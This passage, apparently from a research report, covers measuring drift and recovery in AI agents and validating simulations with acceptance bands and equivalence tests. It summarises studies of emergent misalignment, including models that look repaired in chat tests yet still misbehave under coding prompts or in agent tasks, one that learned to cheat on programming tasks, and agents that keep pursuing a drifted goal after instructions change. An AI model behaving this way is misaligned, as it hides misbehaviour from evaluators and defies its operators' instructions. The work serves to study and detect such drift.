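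The scoring rule can also create a jump. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence rests on coarse measures. In its own experiments, as in earlier ones, an answer counts as misaligned only if a judge gives it fewer than 30 points out of 100 for alignment. Suppose the average score falls linearly from 90 to 10 over 40 steps, and individual answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10.

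| Training step | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Answers below 30 | 0% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The share of misaligned answers stays flat for half of the run and then rises sharply, although the model changes at a constant speed. A researcher who keeps the original scores can check for this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, so the effect does not explain the sharp change in DeepSeek-V3.1.

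Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and reproduced the rapid rise in misaligned answers, but not the internal transition that a 2025 study had reported alongside it. The trained weights changed direction sharply around step 200, but misalignment did not change with them, and many similar changes in direction occurred later in training. An abrupt change in behaviour is therefore better established than an abrupt change inside the model.

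Activations can still give an early warning of misaligned answers. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built from seven traits raised an alarm by the time misaligned answers passed 6 percent, so onset in the activations is a separate event from onset in the answers.

The shape of a drift curve also depends on its horizontal axis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plots misalignment against the model's remaining error on its training data instead of the number of steps. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the error fell. When the error drops within a few steps, the same relationship looks like a jump if plotted against time. A deployed agent with frozen weights has no training error, so the axis could instead be weeks, sessions or the amount of text the agent has processed. Researchers need to choose one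 before they compare curves, because a plateau over weeks may only mean that people have stopped using the agent.

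## Reversibility

A record of drift shows when it began, how fast it grew and where it stopped, but not whether it is reversible. Suppose two agents follow the invented deployment's curve and settle at 40 points. One drifted because of notes in its memory, and the other because its operator kept training it on its own output. Their curves are identical until somebody clears both memories, which returns the first agent to its original behaviour but leaves the second at 40 points. A claim about reversibility therefore has to specify which intervention it refers to.

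### Recovered fraction, recovery time and relapse

The recovered fraction is the share of drift that an intervention removes:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}.$$

An agent whose deviation falls from 40 points to 10 has recovered by 0.75. A negative value means the intervention increased the deviation. A value above 1 means the agent overshot its original behaviour, which is a new deviation rather than a better recovery.

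The fraction of drift removed is unreliable when there was little drift to begin with. If each reading has a standard error of 3 points, the 95 percent interval around a fraction of 0.75 is about ±0.15 when drift falls from 40 points to 10, but ±0.76 when it falls from 8 to 2.

Recovery time is how long the agent takes to complete half of its eventual recovery. Relapse is the share of the removed drift that returns within a stated period. If drift falls from 40 to 10 and is back up to 25 after eight weeks, the relapse is 15 out of 30 points, or 0.5. A new agent in the invented deployment shows no drift in its first eight weeks, so a relapse this early suggests that the intervention left some cause of the drift in place. In a simulation, the recovery time and the relapse period need to be converted with the same speed-up factor as the onset time.

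### Hysteresis

If the constant push in the simple drift model stops, drift decays towards zero with the same half-time as its rise, so the invented deployment would be at 20 points 5.5 weeks after the push stops and at 10 points after 11 weeks. Real drift may not reverse this way. Hysteresis, or path dependence, means that an agent's behaviour depends on its history as well as its present conditions, so drift can persist after its cause has gone.

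*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis as the area between an agent's descent into a bad simulated mood and its recovery. The area was zero for an agent with no stored mood, 4.36 for one whose mood persisted and 21.19 for one whose mood had strong inertia. The experimenters programmed the inertia, so these results demonstrate the measure, not a natural property of agents. A slow but complete recovery can also produce the same area as a fast partial one, which is a drawback when comparing drift.

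### From removing the pressure to retraining

The table lists interventions from shallowest to deepest. The last column gives a placebo for each, an equally large change without the component that is supposed to work.

| Intervention | What can still carry the drift | Possible placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pressure | conversation, memory, weights | change an unrelated part of the workload |
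| Send a corrective message | conversation, memory, weights | a neutral message of the same length |
| Clear the conversation | memory, weights | remove an equally long stretch without drifted content |
| Clear the stored memory | weights, files from earlier work | delete as many unrelated entries |
| Retrain the model | conversation and memory, if kept | as many training steps on neutral data |

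The least invasive intervention that restores the original behaviour indicates where the drift is stored. If an agent recovers as soon as users stop pressing it, it was reacting to its current input. If it recovers only when its memory is cleared, the drift was stored there. When the weights are frozen, clearing the conversation, memory and files must restore the original behaviour, because the agent is then the same as a new one. If it doesn't, somebody has probably changed the model or its settings. Each intervention needs its own copy of the drifted agent, because sending a message and then resetting the memory on the same copy shows only their combined effect.

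*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared several of these depths within single conversations. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, and the experimenter then tried to undo the effect. The test covered seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as restored only if the model's accuracy, its confidence and the probability it assigned to the wrong answer all came close to those of a control without the pressure.

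| Operation | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the pressure, from the user or the system | 2 |
| User withdraws the claim | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Restatement of the task's facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Pressure removed from the history entirely | 14 |

The last result is close to guaranteed, because the model then receives almost the same input as the control. The failures higher up are more informative, although the strict criterion hides large differences between them. With an instruction to ignore the pressure, the recovered fraction for Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the published averages, was 0.99 on one question set and 0.71 on the other. For Mistral-7B, it was only 0.20 on the second set.

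Shnaidman also kept the whole conversation and added reference material containing the right answer. The models then gave the wrong answer less probability than the control did. The formula gives a recovery above 1 here, but the models had learned the answer from the material and had not returned to their earlier state.

A corrective message can work when it supplies the exact information the agent has lost. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a running count of records, then added 10 to one of the model's earlier entries. The error persisted in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. Serval never stopped the reminders, so how often the error would return without them is unknown.

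Many studies measure how much reminders slow further drift, not how much existing drift they remove. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), for example, most reminders slowed a simulated character's drift by 22 to 38 percent, and instructions about specific behaviours slowed it by 87 percent.

Stored memories can preserve a change after its visible cause is removed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) edited an agent's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers and let it collect memories under that description. An AI judge's score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, a recovered fraction of 0.32. The experiment used five tasks and one family of models.

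Clearing memory can also remove information an agent needs. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), repairs that edited only the memory recovered at most 40.7 percent of cases, because they deleted too many useful entries or left the later consequences of the faulty ones in place. A full reset removed every fault, but also everything worth keeping. Researchers should report task performance alongside the recovered fraction, since an agent that has forgotten its project may show no drift but be useless.

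### Inherited goal drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence on agents in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They put models from 2024 and 2025 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, usually to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages push towards the opposing goal of cutting emissions. Drift is essentially the share of the budget in stocks that serve the wrong goal. It is calculated from the current portfolio alone, so an agent's drift can return to zero even after past mistakes.

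Over 30 steps of this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted and the newer models hardly did. The experimenters then had each newer model continue a drifted GPT-4o-mini run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

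A takeover replaces the weights but keeps the conversation, so the result shows that a conversation can pass drift to a model that would not have drifted by itself. It does not show what happens when pressure stops, because the pressure continued throughout.

In a second experiment, the system prompt instructed the agents to minimise emissions until they passed a threshold and then to maximise profit. Most newer models followed the switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so poorly. The task was harder when models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had run the emissions phase and ten further steps. After a 16-step emissions phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps, but after a 32-step phase only GPT-5.1 did.

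The models that failed often put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental holdings left over from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent holds 90 units of the wrong stocks and receives 10 new units per step. If it invests all the new money correctly for ten steps, 90 of its 190 units are still wrong, a drift of 0.47. Menon and colleagues count the retained holdings as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget. A researcher who scored only new purchases would report full recovery.

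When a course of action fills the conversation, some models also continue it after their instructions change. In a third experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude mostly switched.

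Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. After takeovers, GPT-5-mini recovered fully when the system prompt stated that the budget included current holdings, but it had struggled to do so with a vaguer prompt. Most other models improved slightly or not at all with the clearer prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. A model's willingness to put the system prompt above a contradictory user message did not predict its recovery. Qwen3-235B came third on that test, behind the two GPT models, but was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

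Recovery also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments in a simulated emergency room, where agents sorted a queue of patients and the pressure pushed them to sort it differently. After taking over a queue that had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. They suspect the simpler task explains most of the difference. Recovery may also have been easier because an agent can re-sort a queue in one action, whereas a portfolio has to be sold and bought again. A simulation with an easily reset task could therefore overstate how reversible drift is in a deployment where past work is hard to undo.

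### Retraining a misaligned model

The usual remedy for drift in the weights is further training, and a small amount can be enough. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes retraining a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 training steps with four examples of secure code each, about 140 in total, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent.

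Every behaviour in a wider set improved, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Each behaviour therefore needs its own recovered fraction, just as it needs its own entry in the list of changes that describes direction.

Corrective data does not have to match the data that caused the misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 sets of corrective data against each of 12 sources of misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, and misalignment was low after most combinations. Results were similar in two other open models. Retraining is therefore an effective repair, but its success is poor evidence of where the drift came from.

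Very fast recovery can be an artefact. Rao and colleagues alternated harmful and safe financial advice in training, and the misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned when they trained it on harmful advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

Training can also leave traces that ordinary tests miss. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found that a model that had once received alignment training realigned faster the second time, even after other training had weakened the visible effect of the first round. If misalignment leaves a similar trace, a repaired model would drift faster than a new one under the same pressure. Researchers can test this by exposing both models to the original cause of the drift, which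 is a stricter test of relapse than waiting for the repaired model to drift.

### Recovery that only hides the drift

An intervention can also remove drift on the test questions but leave it elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers fell almost to zero. When a system prompt told the model to answer the same questions as a Python string, which resembles the insecure training data, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 percent. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

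That rate is low, amounting to about ten answers, with 100 answers to each of eight questions from three training runs. The effect can be much larger when harmful and harmless examples are mixed from the start. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions and 22.3 percent of the time with the coding prompt. This second experiment concerns prevention, not recovery, but it shows that a model can do well on standard questions and still often give misaligned answers under a different prompt.

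Dubiński and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier result by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. After further training with human feedback, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, so an operator who tested it only in chat would have thought it was repaired.

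To tell whether a model has recovered or its drift is only hidden, researchers should repeat the measurement in the settings where the drift arose, with the same tools, formats and kinds of task, and with the model's reasoning both on and off. If they find no drift, that result applies only to the settings they tested.

### Why a placebo is needed

Almost any interruption produces some recovery. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) started with versions of Qwen2.5-14B that gave misaligned answers 28.5 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice, then trained copies of each for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The recovered fractions in the last column use the original model's rate of about 0.5 percent as the baseline.

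| Further training | Misaligned answers | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the harmful examples' questions | 2.4% | 0.93 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 0.93 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 0.48 |

Without the chat group, the whole 0.93 would have seemed to come from the corrections, although training on ordinary chat achieved about half of it. Ordinary chat also consists of well-behaved answers, so it can have an effect of its own. The comparison isolates what correct medical answers add to that effect. Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training.

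Any text added to a running agent can change its behaviour, sometimes for the worse. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but in no runs without the text. A reminder of the count prevented these errors better than neutral text of the same length, which is evidence that the reminder's content mattered.

The same problem can make drift look more persistent than it is. Tallam repeated the self-description experiment on two models, giving them a memory of 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness. After the original description was restored, the answers were still about 80 percent as far in meaning from the control's answers as they had been before. This could be hysteresis, or just the effect of 50 extra items in the prompt. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot's results fit either explanation. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift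 in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by counting as drift only the extra degradation with biased memories compared with neutral ones.

The timing of an intervention can also create an apparent recovery. If drift is steady at 40 points, random error will sometimes produce a reading of 46. An operator who intervenes because of that reading will see about 40 next time. The recovered fraction will then be about 0.13, even though the intervention had no effect. Taking a second reading before the intervention removes most of this bias, and running an untreated copy shows how much remains.

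### Testing a copy of the deployed agent

Field data on reversibility are scarce because operators rarely withhold a fix from a live system. When an agent misbehaves, they have good reason to correct the prompt, clear the memory and update the model all at once. This may help users, but it leaves no untreated agent for comparison and no way to tell which change worked.

An operator can avoid this conflict by saving the agent's complete state and then repairing the live agent immediately. The saved state must include the conversation, the memory, the working files, the system prompt, the exact model version and settings such as the reasoning allowance. Researchers can then start many copies in a sealed environment where their actions have no outside effects. Several copies receive no treatment, several receive a placebo, and each intervention is given to several others.

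Testing states saved at different dates would also show whether drift becomes harder to reverse over time, as Tallam expects when changes spread from an agent's instructions into its memory. If clearing the conversation reverses the drift in a copy from week 16 but not in one from week 40, the drift probably spread into memory between those weeks.

Copies are better for measuring immediate recovery than relapse. Relapse depends on weeks of further work with users, and the copies have none. Researchers can feed them the messages that users later sent to the live agent, but those users were replying to an agent that had already been repaired. Simulated users can react to the copies, but using them turns part of the field measurement into another simulation. The method also fails if the provider has withdrawn the old model version, so researchers have to run the copies soon after the operator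 saves the state.

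## Combining the signatures into a verdict

A simulation can match the onset and final level of drift in a deployment but still incorrectly predict how well the agent recovers. Whether that is good enough depends on what the simulation is for. Researchers who decide this after seeing the results can find a reason to accept almost any simulation, so they have to set the acceptance criteria before the run.

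1. State the purpose as a decision, such as how often an operator should clear a coding agent's memory.
2. Choose the signatures that matter for the decision, and write down which behaviours, probes and interventions will measure them.
3. Fix an acceptance band for each signature, the range within which a simulated value counts as matching.
4. Reserve at least one signature and keep it out of any tuning.
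5. Tune the simulation if necessary, freeze it and run it.
6. Report the result for every signature, including the failures.

The purpose of a simulation determines how much it has to get right. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (Grimm, Johnston and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes models for demonstration, understanding and prediction. A model for demonstration only has to show a general feature, such as the existence of an equilibrium, whereas a model for prediction has to reproduce several patterns numerically. A simulation meant to show that drift can level off therefore has to produce a plateau, but one used to set a maintenance schedule also has to get the timing right.

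Suppose the operator of the invented deployment wants to know how often to clear the agent's memory. Drift has its onset in week 12, a half-time of 5.5 weeks and a final level of 40 points, and clearing the memory removes 0.75 of it. The researcher reserves the recovered fraction for the final test and reports this profile, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Signature | Acceptance band | Simulation | Result |
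|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | week 6 to 18 | week 10 (8 to 12) | match |
| Direction | cosine of at least 0.8 | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.96) | match |
| Half-time | 3.5 to 7.5 weeks | 7 weeks (5 to 9) | undecided |
| Final level | 32 to 48 points | 46 points (44.4 to 47.6) | match |
| Recovered fraction (reserved) | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.45) | mismatch |

This simulation could help the operator decide when to start checking the agent. The operator can't use it to answer the question about clearing the memory, because it greatly understates how much clearing it achieves, a problem that a score of "three out of five" would have hidden.

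### Setting an acceptance band

The best basis for a band is the variation between repeated deployments of the same agent in similar work. Suppose six deployments had their onsets in weeks 9, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 15. The mean $\bar{x}$ is 12 and the standard deviation $s$ is 2. The range that should contain the onset of a seventh deployment 95 percent of the time is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

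where $n$ is the number of deployments and $t$ is 2.57 for a sample of six. That gives 12 ± 5.6, or roughly week 6 to week 18. A simulated run inside this band could pass for another deployment as far as its onset is concerned.

Ecologists often use a narrower band. In *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal*, Day, McCann and colleagues (2019) accepted simulated averages within 1.96 standard errors of the observed average. For the six onsets, this band runs from week 10.4 to week 13.6, and two of the six real deployments lie outside it. It is suitable for comparing the average of many runs with the average of many deployments, but not for testing a single run. The band also narrows as data accumulate. With 100 deployments, it would extend 0.4 weeks either side of the mean, and most real deployments would fall outside it.

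The purpose limits how wide the band may be. Back pain researchers also have to decide which differences are too small to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) describes one such bound, 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". For drift, the equivalent is the smallest error that would change the operator's decision. The band need not be symmetrical. If an operator plans the first inspection from the simulated onset, a simulation that drifts four weeks too early leads to a wasted inspection, while one that drifts four weeks too late leaves a drifting agent unchecked.

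Sometimes the two limits conflict. If the operator needs to predict the onset to within two weeks but real deployments vary by more than five weeks, no simulation of a typical deployment will be precise enough, since even one real deployment doesn't predict another that well. The researcher should then say so instead of narrowing the band.

A single deployment gives no information about this variation. Refitting its curve or resampling its answers produces a range for the onset, such as week 10 to week 14, but that range only reflects how precisely the onset was measured in this one case. If a simulation's onset falls within that range, the researcher can claim only that it matches this deployment. In *Beyond Corroboration*, Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015) similarly argue that the way cities actually grew is only one of many ways they could have grown.

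The researcher can also reverse the comparison by running the simulation 50 times and checking whether the deployment would look unusual among the runs. If the simulated onsets range from week 8 to week 19, a deployment with an onset in week 12 would not look unusual. But a simulation whose onsets are scattered between week 1 and week 40 would also pass, so the researcher has to set a maximum spread in advance.

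Other ways of setting a bound are weaker. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* (2022), which re-examines an experiment on brain stimulation, sets its bound at the effect size that the earlier study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. For a drift measurement with a standard error of 3 points, that would be about 4.6 points (1.52 × 3). Oddly, this rule allows a wider band when the measurement is less precise. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), which found no substantive basis for a bound, used a conventional small effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. A convention prevents the researcher from choosing the bound to suit the result, but it is unrelated to any decision about an agent.

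### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Researchers often test whether a simulation differs significantly from reality and treat a negative result as a match. *Quantifying the effect of complications on patient flow, costs and surgical throughputs* (2016) did this with a hospital simulation. Real patients waited 11 days on average and simulated patients 9. The simulation completed 193 operations in a year, compared with 164 in reality. Both figures are off by about 18 percent, but the p-values were 0.12 and 0.07, so the study accepted the simulation and called the discrepancies small. Working back from the p-value for waiting time shows that the data are compatible with anything from a correct simulation to one whose waits are about four days too short.

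In *Model validation using equivalence tests*, Robinson and Froese (2004) explain the flaw in the usual test, which assumes that the model is acceptable and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Weak data rarely do, so a poor test is more likely than a good one to validate the model. An equivalence test instead assumes that the model is unacceptable, and the modeller needs enough evidence to reject that assumption.

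The common version, which Lakens (2017) sets out in *Equivalence Tests*, consists of two one-sided tests. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the measured difference between simulation and deployment, SE its standard error and $\pm\delta$ the largest acceptable difference. With a reasonably large sample, the simulation matches if

$$\frac{\hat{\Delta} + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\delta - \hat{\Delta}}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645.$$

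This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent interval around the difference to lie inside the band. Suppose the simulated drift levels off 6 points too high and the band is ±8 points.

| Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | −0.6 to 12.6 | no significant difference (p = 0.13) | match not shown |
| 1 point | 4.4 to 7.6 | significant difference | match |

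The simulation's error is the same in both rows. A researcher using the ordinary test would accept the simulation when the measurement is imprecise and reject it when the measurement is precise. The equivalence test does the reverse, because only the precise measurement shows that the error is smaller than 8 points.

If the interval lies entirely outside the band, the simulation has failed. If it crosses the edge of the band, there is too little data to decide, and more runs or probes may settle it. Researchers can work out beforehand how much data they need. For a perfect simulation to pass 80 percent of the time, the standard error can be at most $\delta/2.93$, which is 2.7 points for a band of ±8.

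*Incorporating buccal mass planar mechanics and anatomical features improves neuromechanical modeling* (2025), which simulates feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, holds that predictions should be both statistically equivalent to the animal data and not statistically different from them. The second condition is hard to justify when the equivalence band already reflects the simulation's purpose. No simulation is exactly right, so with enough data every one will show a statistically significant difference from reality, as in the second row of the table.

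### Filters, rankings and weights

The researcher can combine the results for the individual signatures in several ways, and the choice can determine which simulation ranks first. The table shows the errors of three invented simulations as multiples of the permitted error, so a value above 1 is outside the band.

| Simulation | Onset | Direction | Half-time | Final level | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
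| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pass-or-fail filters leave only A, the one simulation inside every band. Ranking orders the simulations on each signature and adds up their places. B then wins with the lowest total, 7 points, ahead of C with 10 and A with 13, because its huge error on recovery counts the same as any other third place. If the operator's question is about memory resets, the researcher might count recovery three times and average the errors. C then wins with the lowest average error, 0.60, followed by A with 0.87 and B with 1.37.

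Filters are suited to deciding whether a simulation is good enough. Ranking is helpful during development, but it only compares candidates, so it produces a winner even when every simulation is unusable. Weights can reflect the simulation's purpose, but they also let a good score on one signature make up for a failure on another. It is clearer to name the signatures that the simulation must match and report the rest separately.

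Day and colleagues tried six methods of combining patterns into a verdict on one model. They simulated 15 martens, relatives of the weasel, that biologists had released in a Wisconsin forest. Nine versions of the model differed in how a marten decides where to settle, and the team ran each at three walking speeds. They compared the runs with nine patterns, such as how far the animals travelled and how long they took to settle. They counted passes and added ranks, each with and without weights, and also calculated a total error and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures error while allowing for correlations between patterns.

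All six methods ranked the same behaviour first or joint first, in which a marten explores for two weeks and then gradually becomes less choosy. Five methods ranked the fastest of the three walking speeds highest, but the Mahalanobis distance ranked the slowest highest. It gave more weight to the time to settle because that pattern was only weakly correlated with the others, and slow simulated martens took longer to settle, as the real ones had. It could also use only four of the nine patterns. Weighting the patterns did not change the top three.

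The methods agreed on the best model, but its martens settled after 19.6 days on average, while real ones took 37.3. No version of the model matched this pattern. Day and colleagues considered this tolerable because conservation managers care more about where the animals settle than about when, but someone planning how long to track released martens would have to reject the model.

Strict filters can also reject good simulations. If each of five independent bands includes 95 percent of real deployments, only 77 percent of real deployments fall inside all five ($0.95^5$). A perfect simulation would therefore fail almost a quarter of the time. Widening each band to include 99 percent raises the overall figure to 95 percent, but with only six deployments the onset band would then stretch from week 3 to week 21. With 30 deployments and the same standard deviation, a 99 percent band would be about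 as narrow as the 95 percent band from six.

### How often an unrelated simulation would match

A match is impressive only if a simulation that has nothing to do with the deployment would probably have failed. Suppose such a simulation is equally likely to have its onset in any of forty weeks. It will land between week 6.4 and week 17.6 about 28 percent of the time. Rounding this to 0.3 and assuming the same chance for each of the five signatures, the probability that all of them match is

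$$0.3^5 = 0.0024,$$

or 0.24 percent, if they are independent. The probability that exactly four match is $5 \times 0.3^4 \times 0.7$, or 2.8 percent, so at least four match in 3.1 percent of cases. Missing one signature therefore makes the evidence about thirteen times weaker.

The signatures may not be independent. Suppose onset, rate and saturation are fully redundant, so that a simulation that matches one always matches the other two. Only three independent tests remain, and the chance of a full match rises to $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent. The chance of matching at least four signatures is $0.3 \times (1 - 0.7^2)$, or 15 percent, because the simulation must match the redundant group and at least one of direction and recovery.

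To find out how strongly the signatures depend on each other, the researcher can run many simulations with widely varied settings, without tuning any of them, and count how many land in each band. Suppose that each signature matches in 300 of 1,000 runs and that all five match in 12. Independent signatures would have produced two or three full matches. The equivalent number of independent tests, $k$, is the number for which $0.3^k$ equals the observed share:

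$$k = \frac{\ln 0.012}{\ln 0.3} = 3.7.$$

Because 12 is a small count, the plausible range is about 3.2 to 4.2. Counting the runs that match both signatures in each pair shows which signatures overlap. If 210 of the 300 runs that match on rate also match on saturation, the two signatures are closely linked, because only about 90 would match on both if they were independent.

How closely rate and saturation are linked depends on which settings the researcher varies. In the simple model with a constant push and a correction, the strength of the correction affects both the half-time and the final level. Varying only the correction would therefore make rate and saturation completely redundant, while varying the push as well would weaken the link. For this reason, it is better to include several kinds of simulation in the batch. The 0.24 percent figure is the chance that an unrelated simulation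 matches, not the probability that a matching simulation is wrong. The more unrelated simulations people try, the more of them will match.

Tuning has this effect. If a researcher tries 100 unrelated settings, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one matches all five signatures. With only three independent tests, the chance is 94 percent.

### Reserved signatures

After such tuning, the researcher needs a test that the tuning could not influence, such as the agent's recovery after a memory reset. *A Generic Individual-Based Spatially Explicit Model as a Novel Tool* (2016), which describes a fruit fly simulation, sets a high standard for such tests: the modellers should preferably not even know the test patterns during development. In a drift study, a colleague could withhold the recovery data from the researcher until the simulation is frozen.

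Reserving a signature for the final test achieves little if it follows from the ones used for tuning. The batch of varied runs can also show whether it does. Passing the final test provides little new evidence if 90 percent of the runs that match the other four signatures also match on recovery, but considerably more if only 30 percent do.

The marten study shows how a reserved pattern can be weaker evidence than it seems. Day and colleagues reserved the shape of the distribution of travel distances. After choosing the best model, they compared its distances with a standard curve that describes many short journeys and a few long ones. The fit was good (p = 0.84), and they treated it as independent evidence. But they had already used the average and spread of the same distances to choose the model. The high p-value also means only that the test found no significant misfit. *Testing for goodness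 rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions* (2021) points out that nearly all standard tests of fit have this limitation.

If the simulation fails the reserved test, the researcher may improve it and try again, but the signature is no longer reserved. The next version must be tested on new data, such as recovery after a different intervention or in another deployment.

### Wide bands, narrow bands and late choices

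A researcher who wants a match could make the bands wide, so researchers should publish the probability of a full match by chance alongside the verdict. If each band is so wide that an unrelated simulation lands in it 80 percent of the time, that probability is 33 percent for five independent signatures.

Modellers can also run simulations that ought to fail, such as one with no drift, one with drift that grows at a constant rate, and one with the agent's memory, the supposed cause of drift, switched off. Grimm, Johnston and colleagues likewise expect modellers to be able to show that wrong assumptions reproduce important patterns badly. If the deliberately wrong simulations also pass, the bands can't be used to tell right simulations from wrong ones.

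Gallagher and colleagues use randomised simulations to set the error limit. The modeller rejects a simulation on a weak pattern only if its error is as extreme as the worst 5 percent of randomised runs, but on a trend that should be informative, the simulation has to do better than nearly all of them. This prevents the modeller from counting a match as a success when random runs achieve it easily.

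Bands can also be so narrow that they fit the noise in one deployment's record. To check for this, the researcher can leave out one real deployment, set the bands from the others and see whether the omitted one passes. If real deployments regularly fail this test, the researcher shouldn't hold a simulation to those bands.

A harder objection is that a researcher can measure each signature in many ways and report only the versions that match. If ten independent measures each have a 30 percent probability of matching by chance, at least five will match 15 percent of the time. A researcher who reports only five matching measures would appear to have a result with a 0.24 percent probability of occurring by chance.

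A dated plan that lists the measures and bands in advance prevents this, as long as the researcher also reports the measures that failed. Psychologists already set equivalence bounds this way. For example, *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* (2026) preregistered the range of correlations it would consider too small to matter (−0.15 to 0.15) and calculated the sample size from that bound. Registration does not make the choices right, and the only remedy that Grimm, Johnston and colleagues offer is to state which patterns the modeller used and why, so that others can dispute the choice.

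### Simulations that can produce any profile

A simulation may match a deployment only because it can be adjusted to match anything. The simple drift curve is an extreme case, because a researcher can set its onset, rate and final level separately to match any deployment. When a simulation has more components, and especially when the speed-up factor is also fitted, it is hard to tell by inspection how adjustable the simulation is.

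Chérel and colleagues developed Pattern Space Exploration to find out what a model can produce. Most search methods look for settings that bring a model closer to a target. This one has no target and looks for settings that produce something new:

1. Choose two or three measures of the outcome and divide their possible values into cells, like the squares of a map.
2. Run the model with random settings and count how many results land in each cell.
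3. Pick settings whose results landed in rarely visited cells, combine them in pairs and change them slightly at random.
4. Run the model with the new settings, update the counts, keep one set of settings for each occupied cell and repeat.

The number of occupied cells shows the range of outcomes the search has found. Chérel and colleagues tested the method on a model of flocking with five adjustable settings. The search found all five types of collective motion that physicists had already described, from particles that wander independently to flocks that move like a liquid or a solid. It also found many more distinct outcomes than did three standard methods that spread trial settings evenly over their possible values.

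They then examined a model of 1,145 Soviet cities that earlier work had fitted to history. Between 1959 and 1989, the total population of these cities grew and the differences in size between them increased. The search, which took about 36 million runs, found 4,555 distinct outcomes. Total population could rise or fall, and the differences in size could increase or decrease, in every combination. In some runs, half of the population disappeared within 30 years, and most cities shrank to a tenth or a hundredth of their size in the first eleven years.

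Reproducing what happened is weaker evidence for a model that can also produce the opposite. Chérel and colleagues mainly use strange outcomes to find faults in a model. An impossible outcome may mean that a mechanism is wrong, or only that a setting was unreasonable. They deliberately left the ranges of settings wide, so the population collapse doesn't by itself refute the model with its fitted settings. An unfamiliar but plausible outcome can instead serve as a prediction.

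For drift, a researcher could divide onset, half-time and final level into ten ranges each, which makes 1,000 cells. A match with the deployment's cell means very little if the simulation can reach 900 cells, but is much more informative if it can reach only 40. The researcher can then fix some settings using logs or separate experiments and check how many cells the simulation can still reach.

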